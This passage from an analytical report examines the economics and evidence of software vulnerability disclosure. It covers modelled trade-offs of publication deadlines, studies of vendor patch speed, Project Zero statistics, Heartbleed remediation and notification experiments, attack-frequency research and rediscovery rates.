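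Arora and his co-authors reached the same general conclusion without relying on particular figures. Someone who wants to minimize the total cost would usually set a deadline that makes the vendor act sooner than it would like, rather than publish instantly or keep the flaw secret forever. An exception is when attackers are already using the flaw, because customers are then suffering much of the damage anyway and waiting protects them less. CERT/CC's rule of publishing early in such cases fits this reasoning. The economists also found that giving a vendor longer does not always lead to a better patch.

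For an unpaid volunteer, k may be close to zero, in which case even a large rise in users' losses barely changes the best date. Money or extra programmers would probably help more, because they lower C(t).

### How soon would attackers have found it?

The daily loss under secrecy depends on rediscovery, although the vendor's model treats it as known. A second illustration, built for this report, shows how large the effect is.

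Suppose that attackers do not yet know about a flaw, and that on any given day they have the same small chance, r, of finding it. If r is 0.01, they take 100 days on average. Once they find it they do damage d per day until the vendor fixes it on day T. The expected harm from keeping the flaw secret is then

d[T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r].

The second term inside the square brackets is the average number of quiet days, the days before the fix when attackers don't yet know about the flaw. The harm is the daily damage multiplied by the number of remaining days before the fix, when attackers know about the flaw.

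If the finder publishes at once, attackers know about the flaw from the first day and there are no quiet days. If publication also makes the vendor hurry and the fix arrives on an earlier day, S, the harm is dS. Publishing at once is better if it brings the fix forward by more than the number of quiet days lost.

Suppose T is 120 days and S is 85. The 35-day difference is about the speed-up that Arora, Telang and colleagues measured among real vendors. Publication then does less harm than secrecy only if attackers would have taken less than about 36 days on average to find the flaw themselves. The table gives the expected days of damage. Its last column is for a vendor that receives a private report with a deadline and finishes the patch on day 85, before anyone publishes the flaw.

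| Average time for attackers to find the flaw | Keep it secret, fix on day 120 | Publish at once, fix on day 85 | Private deadline, fix on day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 100 | 85 | 65 |
| 36 days | 85 | 85 | 52 |
| 100 days | 50 | 85 | 28 |
| 1 year | 18 | 85 | 9 |

Publishing at once breaks even if attackers would take 36 days on average to find the flaw themselves, which gives them about a 96% chance of finding it before day 120. A finder who publishes at once should therefore be almost certain that attackers would have found the flaw fairly soon anyway.

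Reporting a flaw privately with a deadline for publication does better than either alternative in every row, because it speeds up the fix while still keeping the flaw from the public for a time. The results in the last column hold only if the vendor believes the threat to publish.

People disagreed about r long before anyone could measure it well. Swire compared the market for flaws to the stock market. In the strongest version of the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect everything that anybody knows, including private information. Swire thought that supporters of open source were assuming something similar about hackers, that they already knew of any flaw a researcher might publish. Shostack replied that attackers need to know only enough to get in, and that it is hard to tell how well information travels underground. Swire had heard from programmers that finding new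 flaws takes expertise and a lot of hard work. Aitel answered that most people who did it earned between a petrol-station attendant's pay and a first-year lawyer's, so it could not be all that hard.

AI tools have probably raised r, the rate at which attackers find a bug. The Linux developers advise treating any bug found with AI help as already public, which amounts to assuming that secrecy would protect users for hardly any time. Duplicate reports don't measure r directly, because the people who report the same bug on the same day are mostly researchers, but the rates at which researchers and attackers find bugs probably rise together.

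### When no fix is coming

In this example, publication helps only by speeding up the fix. If nobody can ever fix the flaw, publishing it just removes the quiet days before attackers would have found it themselves. Over a long enough period, there are 1/r such days on average, so publication adds about d/r of harm. If attackers would have taken 100 days to find the flaw, publication adds 100 days of damage.

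Swire had seen the same limit in the history of codes. At times, the best codebreakers could read anything the best code-makers sent. Publishing a weakness then would have shown more people how to read the messages without giving anyone a better code. He allowed that it might slightly raise the chance of a breakthrough, but users would have suffered extra attacks in the meantime.

The calculation changes if people can lower the daily damage, d, in some other way, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine or keeping sensitive data off it. Suppose again that attackers would take 100 days on average to find the flaw themselves, and that people take precautions only if someone publishes it. Over one year, the precautions would have to cut daily damage by about 27% to make up for losing those 100 days without attacks. Over ten years, a cut of less than 3% would be enough, because the precautions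 would reduce damage throughout a much longer period.

This makes publishing an unfixable flaw look better than one might expect, but only if attackers would have found it fairly soon. If they would have taken ten years on average, precautions would have to cut the damage over those ten years by about 63%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about precautions. If victims would notice the first attacks and protect themselves anyway, publication helps only during the time before they do.

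### More attackers, better-prepared users and better software

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the daily damage, d, is the same whether or not the finder publishes. A secret flaw may be known to only one group of attackers, while a published one is available to all of them, including those with little skill. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of attacks on real systems, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. In the example, if publication raises the daily damage by more than about 41%, publishing at once does more harm than secrecy even if attackers would have found the flaw on the first day, because 85 days at the higher rate cause more damage than 120 days at the lower one.

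Users' precautions work in the opposite direction, and they matter even if a patch is on its way. An administrator who knows about a flaw can switch off the faulty program and wait for the vendor, as Littlefield did after 8lgm's announcement. If such measures halve the damage, publication reaches its break-even point when attackers would have needed about 126 days on average, instead of 36. Arora, Telang and Xu found that workarounds justify a shorter deadline, but that they can sometimes raise the total cost, because users who can protect themselves impose a cost on those who can't.

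The other omission is harder to quantify because it concerns flaws that do not exist yet. A vendor that expects outsiders to publish its mistakes has a reason to make fewer, and may spend more on testing its next product before release. This was a large part of Schneier's case for disclosure, and a calculation about one flaw cannot include it. Publishing a flaw could do more harm than good to the product's current users and still be worthwhile if it makes enough later products safer. The private deadline may provide much of the same incentive with less harm, since the vendor still has to admit to the flaw when it releases the patch.

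## Does disclosure make vendors and users repair flaws sooner?

Schneier believed that only publicity made vendors hurry, but neither he nor his opponents had measured how fast vendors worked. Arora, Krishnan and two other economists later studied how publishing a flaw affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Their paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq.

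The economists used a hazard model, which medical researchers also use to study patient survival. It estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already released one. The model can include flaws that still had no patch when the study ended, because it takes into account how long they had gone unpatched. A simple average of patching times would have to leave out these flaws, which are the ones vendors handled worst. The hazard model can also treat a flaw as secret until somebody publishes it and as public from then on.

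Once a flaw was public, the daily chance of a patch was nearly two and a half times as high. The number of days this saves depends on how fast the vendor was to begin with. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any day while the flaw is secret will take 100 days on average. If publication raises that chance to 2.4%, the average falls to about 42 days.

Four years earlier, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) put the increase in the patching rate at 137%, or 2.37 times the old rate, which is close to the later version's figure. It also estimated that immediate publication of a flaw brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

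### Did publication cause the difference?

Finders chose which flaws to publish, and their choices may have depended on how soon a patch was coming. If a finder publishes because the vendor has ignored the report for months, publication will look less effective than it is, since that vendor would have been slow anyway. It will look more effective than it is if the finder waits until a patch is nearly ready.

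Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. In 2006 the economists suggested that this might be because CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and because vendors valued its analysis. If so, a good private report from a trusted sender also speeds up a patch, and some of the speed that people credit to publicity may come from good coordination.

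Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched flaws that let an attacker read or alter data faster than flaws whose main risk was knocking a system offline. Vendors also responded faster under pressure from legislation, which suggests that publicity is only one way to speed up patching.

A later check of the economists' result is harder to interpret. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reanalysed data the economists had shared, covering 2001 to 2003. In a simple comparison, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post's explanation was that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded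 that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

But the blog's interpretation of its first model seems to be backwards. In this kind of model, a positive number means a higher daily chance of a patch, and so a shorter wait. The published results give a positive number for private reports on average. The numbers for severe flaws and open-source products are also positive, which fits the economists' finding that vendors patched those sooner. On this interpretation, vendors patched private flaws of average severity faster than public ones in 2001 and 2002, and the pattern reversed only in 2003.

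The blog calls its own averaging "hand waving" and the quality of that model very poor, so it is not a strong reason to reject the published study, which got consistent results from a second data set. Still, the estimated effect can evidently change direction depending on how a researcher adjusts for which flaws became public. It seems reasonable to believe publication sped up patches in the early 2000s, but not to rely on 29 days as a precise figure.

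The period is also old. Microsoft declared security its highest priority in the middle of it, and many vendors now have staff to receive reports. But reluctant vendors were still a problem in the early 2010s and probably later, according to *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* by Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen. They searched 4,867 entries in a public database of exploits for finders' accounts of dealing with vendors.

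According to their log, one finder contacted the software company CyberLink in October 2011 and got a reply the same day. CyberLink updated the product in November, but the exploit still worked. A month later, having heard nothing more, the finder published it. A database of published exploits probably overrepresents such disputes, because finders who are satisfied with the vendor have less reason to publish.

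### What an announcement costs a vendor

In the economists' model of a vendor's costs, publicity works by making the vendor bear more of the harm from its flaw. Share prices give a rough idea of how much. In an event study of software vulnerability announcements, Telang and Wattal (2007) predicted how each vendor's shares should have moved that day from the movement of the whole market, and treated the difference as the effect of the news. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on average, or $300 million for a company worth $50 billion, and they lost more if no patch was ready.

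A vendor can avoid that extra loss by finishing the patch before the finder's deadline, which helps explain why the threat of publication works. The result is weaker evidence of lasting damage, since a share price that falls on the day of an announcement may recover later. Investors may also have become used to such news. By 2025, Willis hoped that the industry no longer found the mere existence of vulnerabilities surprising or alarming. That would make it easier for vendors to be open about flaws, but it would also weaken the penalty meant to make them hurry.

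### How often vendors meet a deadline

According to Google Project Zero, for more than a decade Google's researchers reported flaws without a deadline and let vendors decide when to publish. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

The results under the 90-day deadline look much better. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the first 154 repaired flaws within 90 days. Google's Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws from February 2015, when the grace period began, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, before users had a patch. It has rarely needed to publish unpatched flaws, but has done so often enough for vendors to believe that it will.

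Schoen (2022) broke down the flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors had since fixed.

| Vendor | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 24 of 25 | 25 |
| Google | 53 of 56 | 44 |
| Apple | 73 of 84 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 61 of 80 | 83 |
| Oracle | 3 of 7 | 109 |
| All vendors | 294 of 346 | 61 |

Microsoft's average fix time is close to the deadline, and the company often used the grace period. Schoen suspected that its monthly update schedule was the reason, since a patch that just misses one release has to wait a month for the next. Across all vendors, the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But the sample is small, and the team's researchers choose what to study, so some of the improvement may come from a change in what they studied.

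These figures can't show how much of the speed comes from the deadline, because there is no comparison group of similar reports without a deadline. Project Zero's reports are also unusual because they come from a team that vendors know and trust, and they include a detailed technical description and often a suggested patch. Schoen warned that vendors might act on them faster than on other people's reports.

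The best evidence that the deadline speeds up repairs is probably the comparison with Google's earlier practice, although vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years.

Deadlines may leave other users waiting longer for repairs. Project Zero understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports that have no deadline. If a vendor has a fixed number of programmers, fixing the flaws Project Zero reports sooner may delay fixes for others, and the average repair time for Project Zero's reports will not include that delay. The team hopes that vendors will rank flaws by impact once more finders set deadlines. That would improve the order of repairs but would not reduce the backlog, a limitation that matters more as AI tools add to the number of reports.

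Google sometimes misses these deadlines too. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed six flaws reported that year that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five were in Google's own products, Android and Pixel.

### From the patch to the user

A vendor can write a patch quickly and still be slow to ship it to users. Schoen could see this in web browsers whose code is public, by separating the time programmers took to write a patch from the time the company then took to ship it.

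| Browser software | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit (used by Apple's Safari) | 11.6 | 61.1 |

In the second period, the patch is public but ordinary users can't yet install the repaired browser. WebKit's programmers wrote patches faster than Firefox's, but WebKit's users waited about twice as long for the repaired browser. Firefox delays adding security patches to its public code to shorten this period, so a slower first period isn't always worse for users.

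On phones, there can be another delay before a fix reaches users. In one case in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software after 36 days, but the team didn't know of a protected phone until three weeks later. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that the team had closed by 3 November, only 11 had a date when the first user's device was known to be protected. Devices may have been protected in the other cases too, but we can't tell from a record of quick fixes how quickly users got them.

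The most detailed study of what users do next concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer connected to a website could test whether the connection was still working by sending a short message, along with its length, and asking for the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent a few characters but claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned those characters followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

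OpenSSL published the Heartbleed flaw and its patch together on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had been vulnerable. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 were safe within two days. Publicity on that scale evidently got the largest companies to act.

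Smaller sites were slower to fix the flaw. Two days after the announcement, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. That share fell mostly in the first two weeks and was still 3.1% on 4 June. Ten networks, most of them belonging to web-hosting or cloud companies, held over half of the vulnerable servers on the internet. When several of them installed the patch in late April, the share of all encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

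Durumeric and colleagues thought that poor coordination of the disclosure caused some of the delay. Google found the flaw on 21 March and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The next day a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently. When OpenSSL's developers heard about the second discovery, they rushed to release the patch. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and the network-equipment maker Cisco got no advance warning, so they could not have updates ready for their users.

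A site that installed the patch could still be in danger, because an attacker might already have copied its secret encryption key. Its owner also needed to replace that key and the digital certificate that goes with it, which proves the site's identity. About 73% of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April installed the patch within a month, but only 10% took the less familiar step of replacing their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key and so gained no protection.

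### Telling people that their own machines are vulnerable

Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for machines that were still vulnerable. They excluded devices such as printers and security cameras, which made up 56% of what they found, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them. They then looked up the abuse-reporting e-mail address for each remaining network and randomly divided the roughly 4,600 contacts into two groups. On 28 April, they e-mailed each contact in the first group a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to instructions. They e-mailed the second group on 7 May.

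After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had started patching, against 26.8% of those still waiting for the e-mail, a relative increase of 47%. Because the early e-mail went to a randomly chosen group, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of vendors. The measure is generous, though, because a contact counted once it had patched one machine on its list. The second group caught up after getting its e-mail, and both groups levelled off at around 57%.

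The researchers also sent a short survey to people who had replied positively, and 17 answered. All 17 already knew about Heartbleed, and their organisations had already acted on it. They usually explained that the machines still vulnerable were not under the organisation's direct control or had been missed by its own scans. So the e-mail probably helped by identifying which machines to look at, which news coverage could not do. The sample is tiny, and people who send a friendly reply to a security researcher are likely to be more diligent than average.

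Notifications about flaws less famous than Heartbleed had weaker results. For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about three kinds of problem. Some had left industrial control systems reachable from the internet. Others seemed to have forgotten to put a firewall around services that used IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. The rest had machines that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. The researchers varied whom they contacted, how much detail they included and which language they used, and compared the results with those of organisations they had not notified.

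Messages worked best when they were detailed and went directly to the network's own contact rather than through a national response centre. Such messages produced a real improvement over the comparison group. But most of the organisations did nothing, and many that acted fixed only part of the problem. A second message did not help.

Ben Stock and colleagues had even more trouble with ordinary websites. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), they sent 35,832 vulnerability reports and tracked a comparison group. Site owners read only 2,064 of the reports (5.8%), and about 40% of those led to a repair. That comes to roughly 800 repairs, which helps explain why the campaign made only a marginal difference. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still vulnerable.

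The overall figure was therefore low more because the researchers had no reliable way to reach owners than because owners were unwilling to act. Many were willing to fix a flaw once they knew about it. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), finding dependable contact details for so many people is still a challenge.

Reaching people may not be enough if they have little reason to act. A vendor that misses a deadline risks bad publicity, but the owner of a neglected server usually faces no deadline. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied the stronger measure of quarantining vulnerable machines until their owners repaired them. Like a publication deadline, quarantine gives the person who can fix the flaw a reason not to delay. However, it requires the power to cut the machine off, which the finder of a flaw rarely has.

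### Better software next time

Schneier argued in part that vendors who expect exposure will make fewer mistakes. None of these studies measured whether they do. Project Zero reports that one vendor doubled how often it released security updates in response to the deadline, and that its researchers' advice often leads to changes that go beyond the reported flaw. More frequent updates improve how the vendor repairs its products, but they could happen even if each new version had as many flaws as the last.

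The broader changes, such as removing unnecessary features that an attacker could reach or eliminating a whole class of similar mistakes, are closer to what Schneier had in mind. Project Zero cites such changes as a reason to publish technical details even after a patch is out, since other programmers can learn from the details. But it is describing the benefits of its own policy, and it gives no count of later flaws or comparison with products it did not examine.

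The disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, drew attention and money to the wider problem of neglected open-source projects. Durumeric and colleagues noted that OpenSSL received very little support even though most secure websites depended on it, and thought a code review would probably have caught the flaw. Within weeks of the announcement, the Linux Foundation and several large technology companies set up a fund for such projects, and OpenSSL was among the first candidates for money.

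Website owners were slower to adopt a broader precaution called forward secrecy, which gives each connection its own temporary key so that someone who later steals the site's main key can't use it to read old traffic. Heartbleed showed why a site might want this, yet in May 2014 only 44% of the connections the researchers observed used it. Its use grew between March and April, but no faster than between January and February. From April to August it hardly grew at all, and the researchers did not know why.

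## Does publishing flaws lead to fewer attacks?

Publishing a flaw can get it fixed sooner but still leave users worse off if it leads to more attacks than the earlier fix prevents. Attacks are harder to count than patches, which vendors announce, because attackers try to stay hidden and many victims never find out that someone broke in. Researchers have had to rely on the systems they could monitor, such as decoy computers, company networks and antivirus customers' computers.

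### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used recordings from 14 honeypots. A honeypot is a computer that exists only to attract attacks, so almost anyone who connects to it has bad intentions. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week each, from November 2002 to December 2003. The economists picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attacks on each one. Some of the flaws were still secret during the early recordings, and attackers were already using a few of these.

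The economists then estimated how attacks changed when a flaw became public or got a patch. They made a simple comparison between groups of flaws and ran a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time. The table shows the change in attacks per honeypot per day.

| | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a public flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison between groups | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
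| Each flaw compared with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

Both methods showed more attacks after someone published or patched a secret flaw. They gave different results for patching a flaw that was already public. In a third model, which also accounted for the time since the flaw became public and the time since it was patched, patching a public flaw reduced attacks. Patching a secret flaw, which also makes it public, caused a spike in attacks that then slowly died down.

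The economists attributed the spike to attackers using patches to find the flaws. When a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. The economists added that attackers would have little reason to use a patch this way unless they expected many users to be slow to install it.

This fits what happened with React, but the evidence for the spike is weak. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In the comparison between groups, the increase of 0.25 attacks a day has a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance. The third model predicts dozens of attacks a day on a single honeypot after publication, but the recorded average was below one, so I trust the direction of the estimated effect more than its size. Honeypots also attract mainly crude attacks. They count attempts rather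 than damage, and attempts on patched machines usually fail.

### Attacks that start sooner and end sooner

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets under full disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, generated by intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a network for signs of attack.

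*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016) found about the same total number of attacks whether the finder told everyone at once (full disclosure) or told the vendor first (limited disclosure). Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner but also ended sooner. The paper argues that attackers abandon a method when it stops working, so the earlier end suggests that full disclosure also got defenders to protect themselves sooner. For this reason, it does not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

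Their reading is reasonable but indirect, because the alerts record when attackers stopped trying, not when companies installed protection. Equal numbers of attacks can also do different amounts of harm. An attack in the first week, before most companies have a patch, is more likely to succeed than one in the tenth. If full disclosure moves attacks into that first week, the same number of attempts could lead to more break-ins.

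Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suspect that attackers choose these times because security staff are already stretched. They also point out, in their article for LSE Business Review, that poorer or less sophisticated people may suffer more of the harm. A small shop, for example, probably can't act on a public warning the same afternoon, as a bank with a security team can.

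### Flaws that attackers were already using

A *zero-day attack* uses a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed to the public. These attacks are difficult to study because antivirus programs don't recognise them at the time. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, solved this problem with a log from the antivirus company Symantec, which recorded the program files that consenting customers had downloaded, whether or not anyone suspected them. Bilge and Dumitras took files that Symantec later identified as exploiting a known flaw and looked for them in the log. If a file was there before the flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

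They found 18 such flaws in Windows and Windows software between 2008 and 2011, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used this way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the data. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

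This evidence gives some support to both sides of the old argument. Skilled attackers did use secret flaws for months without anyone noticing, as Weld Pond had warned they could. Culp's warning that publication would give the flaws to many more people also seems to have been right.

The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus programs afterwards. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so some of the increase might have happened anyway as criminals copied one another. They probably missed many secret attacks. Their method overlooked 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, partly because it could not follow exploits hidden in documents such as PDFs.

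Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker has found. It does suggest that the threat of disclosure changes how attackers behave. In 2011, attackers sent the file they used to break into the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to get as much use out of it as they could. Some buyers of secret exploits pay in instalments and stop paying if a patch appears.

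### Exploits that come out before the patch

Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) found evidence of attacks on only 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws in the public catalogue for 2019. For three-quarters of those 473 flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks, and attacks on only about 6% reached one organisation in a hundred. So most published flaws were not followed by the wave of attacks that Culp feared, or at least nobody detected one.

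The firms then asked whether publishing exploit code before the patch was ready made a difference. When the code came first, attacks occurred 47 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Kenna Security's press release, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), presented this as a 47-day advantage for attackers.

The 47-day difference doesn't show that early exploit code made attackers faster, because the firms counted from the day of the patch. Suppose attackers always need 60 days after exploit code appears. If the code comes out 30 days before the patch, attacks begin 30 days after the patch. If it comes out 17 days after the patch, attacks begin 77 days after it. The difference is 47 days, although the attackers worked at the same speed both times. Users do still lose 47 days in which they could have installed the patch.

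Kenna Security commissioned the research and supplied the data, and Cyentia did the analysis. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in showing that exploit code is a useful warning sign. But the firms also offered an explanation that would undermine their main finding. Public exploit code helps security companies write *signatures*, the patterns that detection systems use to recognise an attack. The attacks may already have been happening, and early code may only have helped security companies detect them sooner.

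Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) tested this with repair data from nearly 500 organisations and flaws published since 2017. The gap grew to 98 days, partly because the two firms followed the flaws for longer. Signatures came out later when exploit code preceded the patch, which counts against the rival explanation. Organisations also took about 10 days longer to repair these flaws (63 days on average, against 53), so early exploit code does not seem to have made them act faster.

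Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attacks fell on the day a signature came out, and the firms took this as a sign that signatures were not uncovering many hidden attacks. But they counted attacks over two years, so even if attackers had been active at a steady rate, any single day would contain only about 0.14% of the total. And for 17% of the flaws, someone detected an attack on the day the signature came out, which suggests that at least some attacks had begun unseen.

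The firms concluded that releasing exploit code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders. I think they are probably right, but finders often publish early because the vendor has been unresponsive, and an unresponsive vendor's users may be in more danger anyway. The firms also found that flaws with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as many attacks as those without, but this result has the same problem, because people tend to write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking.

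Attackers have also become quicker since these studies. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and CISA listing it as under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5.

### Does removing bugs one at a time make software safer?

None of these studies found that publishing a flaw without a patch reduced the total number of attacks on it. Much of the case for disclosure therefore depends on whether the software becomes safer afterwards, and in 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that it might not.

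Rescorla (2004) explained on a mailing list that a flaw known only to an honest researcher does no harm until attackers find it too or someone publishes it. By his argument, publishing the flaw with a patch is therefore worthwhile if attackers would soon have found it anyway. It could also be worthwhile if each repair left attackers noticeably fewer flaws to find. But if a program has a thousand flaws and researchers remove ten, an attacker will hardly notice.

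Rescorla's paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, used public records of flaws to check whether people found fewer of them in a program as it aged. He saw no substantial improvement and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. If it did, he argued, there was no reason to believe that disclosure reduced the overall cost of break-ins. The data were too poor to show that the rate was falling, but they did not show that it was steady or that the supply of flaws was endless.

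*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) had better data on a single product, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are known for taking security seriously. The study followed OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code. It found that 62% of the flaws had been there since the start of that period.

They then found strong evidence that people were reporting flaws in that original code less often over time. Separating old code from new matters because, if programmers keep adding code with new flaws, total reports may stay level even while the old code improves. The improvement was slow, though. The original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. An earlier analysis by Ozment had predicted faster progress, and he later added a note in which he told readers to use the newer results.

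Shi, Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covers 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. In these two projects at least, the second finding counts against Schneier's hope that exposure would teach vendors to make fewer mistakes.

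All of these researchers counted reports of flaws, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people writing security fixes at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. OpenSSL is a clearer example. After Heartbleed, its programmers tripled their monthly code changes, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Those published flaws would have made OpenSSL seem to be getting worse just when people had finally started to look after it.

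The effect of effort could also run the other way in OpenBSD, if people got bored with the old code and searched it less. Still, I find Ozment and Schechter more convincing than Rescorla on old code that rarely changes. People seem able to slowly deplete the flaws in it. Rescorla's pessimism may be closer to the truth for a product that gains new features every month.

### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

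Rescorla's argument depends heavily on how common rediscovery is, and three well-known estimates cover the period before AI tools became good at finding flaws. Ozment published one in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), and Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published another in *Taking Stock* (2017). The third is in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) by RAND, a research institute that got rare access to a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and their exploits.

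| Estimate | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft credited more than one independent finder | About 8% of flaws |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris | Two people reported the same flaw in Firefox, Chrome, Android or OpenSSL | 15% to 20% within a year |
| RAND | Someone outside the group made one of its secret flaws public | 5.7% within a year |

RAND's figure is low partly because the flaws it studied belonged to people who collect exploits. They want their exploits to last, so they have good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. RAND could also detect a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so it would have missed a foreign spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

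Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products, some with programs that pay for bug reports. Many people search these products at once, often with similar tools, so two people are more likely to find the same flaw. Even so, their figure for how often this happens may be too low for flaws that stay secret, because people stop reporting a flaw once it has a patch. Ozment's count has the same problem, and it also leaves out anyone Microsoft did not credit.

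None of the three measured how often attackers find flaws, which is what users need to know. But we can compare their estimates with the earlier example, in which publishing at once did less harm than secrecy only if attackers would have found the flaw within about 36 days on average. The fastest rate Herr and his co-authors reported was for Android, where people rediscovered about 20% of flaws within 90 days. If the chance of rediscovery stayed the same every day, the average wait would be about 400 days. In the earlier example, publishing at once did nearly five times as much damage as secrecy when the average wait was a year. Immediate publication would make sense on this ground alone only if attackers were far better at finding flaws than these researchers.

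An average can mislead, though, because discoveries come in clusters. Google and Codenomicon found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, after it had been in OpenSSL for about two years. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, gave one reason in a reply to Rescorla on Bugtraq. When people learn of a new type of mistake, researchers and attackers both start searching other programs for it. His example was the "off by one" error, in which a program miscounts by one and goes just past the end of its data. Others will therefore probably soon find a flaw that was discovered with a newly published technique, but they may take years to find an odd one in a neglected program.

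### Removing a whole class of flaws

Cramer's point also applies to defenders, who can learn about a type of mistake and then prevent it everywhere. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security made this objection to Rescorla in 2004. He thought the real benefit of finding flaws came when the security community learned from them and worked out complete solutions. If he was right, it hardly matters whether researchers can use up the supply of bugs by finding them one at a time.

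Memory safety is the best example. In the older languages C and C++, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for its data unless the programmer remembers to check. Heartbleed happened because one such check was missing, and the patch added it. A memory-safe language such as Java or Rust runs these checks automatically, or its compiler rejects code that might break the rules. A programmer can still make the same mistake, but the program will normally stop instead of exposing data such as passwords.

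Changing how new code is written can have a large effect. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its programmers began writing much of their new code in memory-safe languages. This drop makes sense even though they left most of the old code alone, if old code has fewer flaws left as it ages, as seems to have happened in OpenBSD. Most of the remaining danger would then come from new code.

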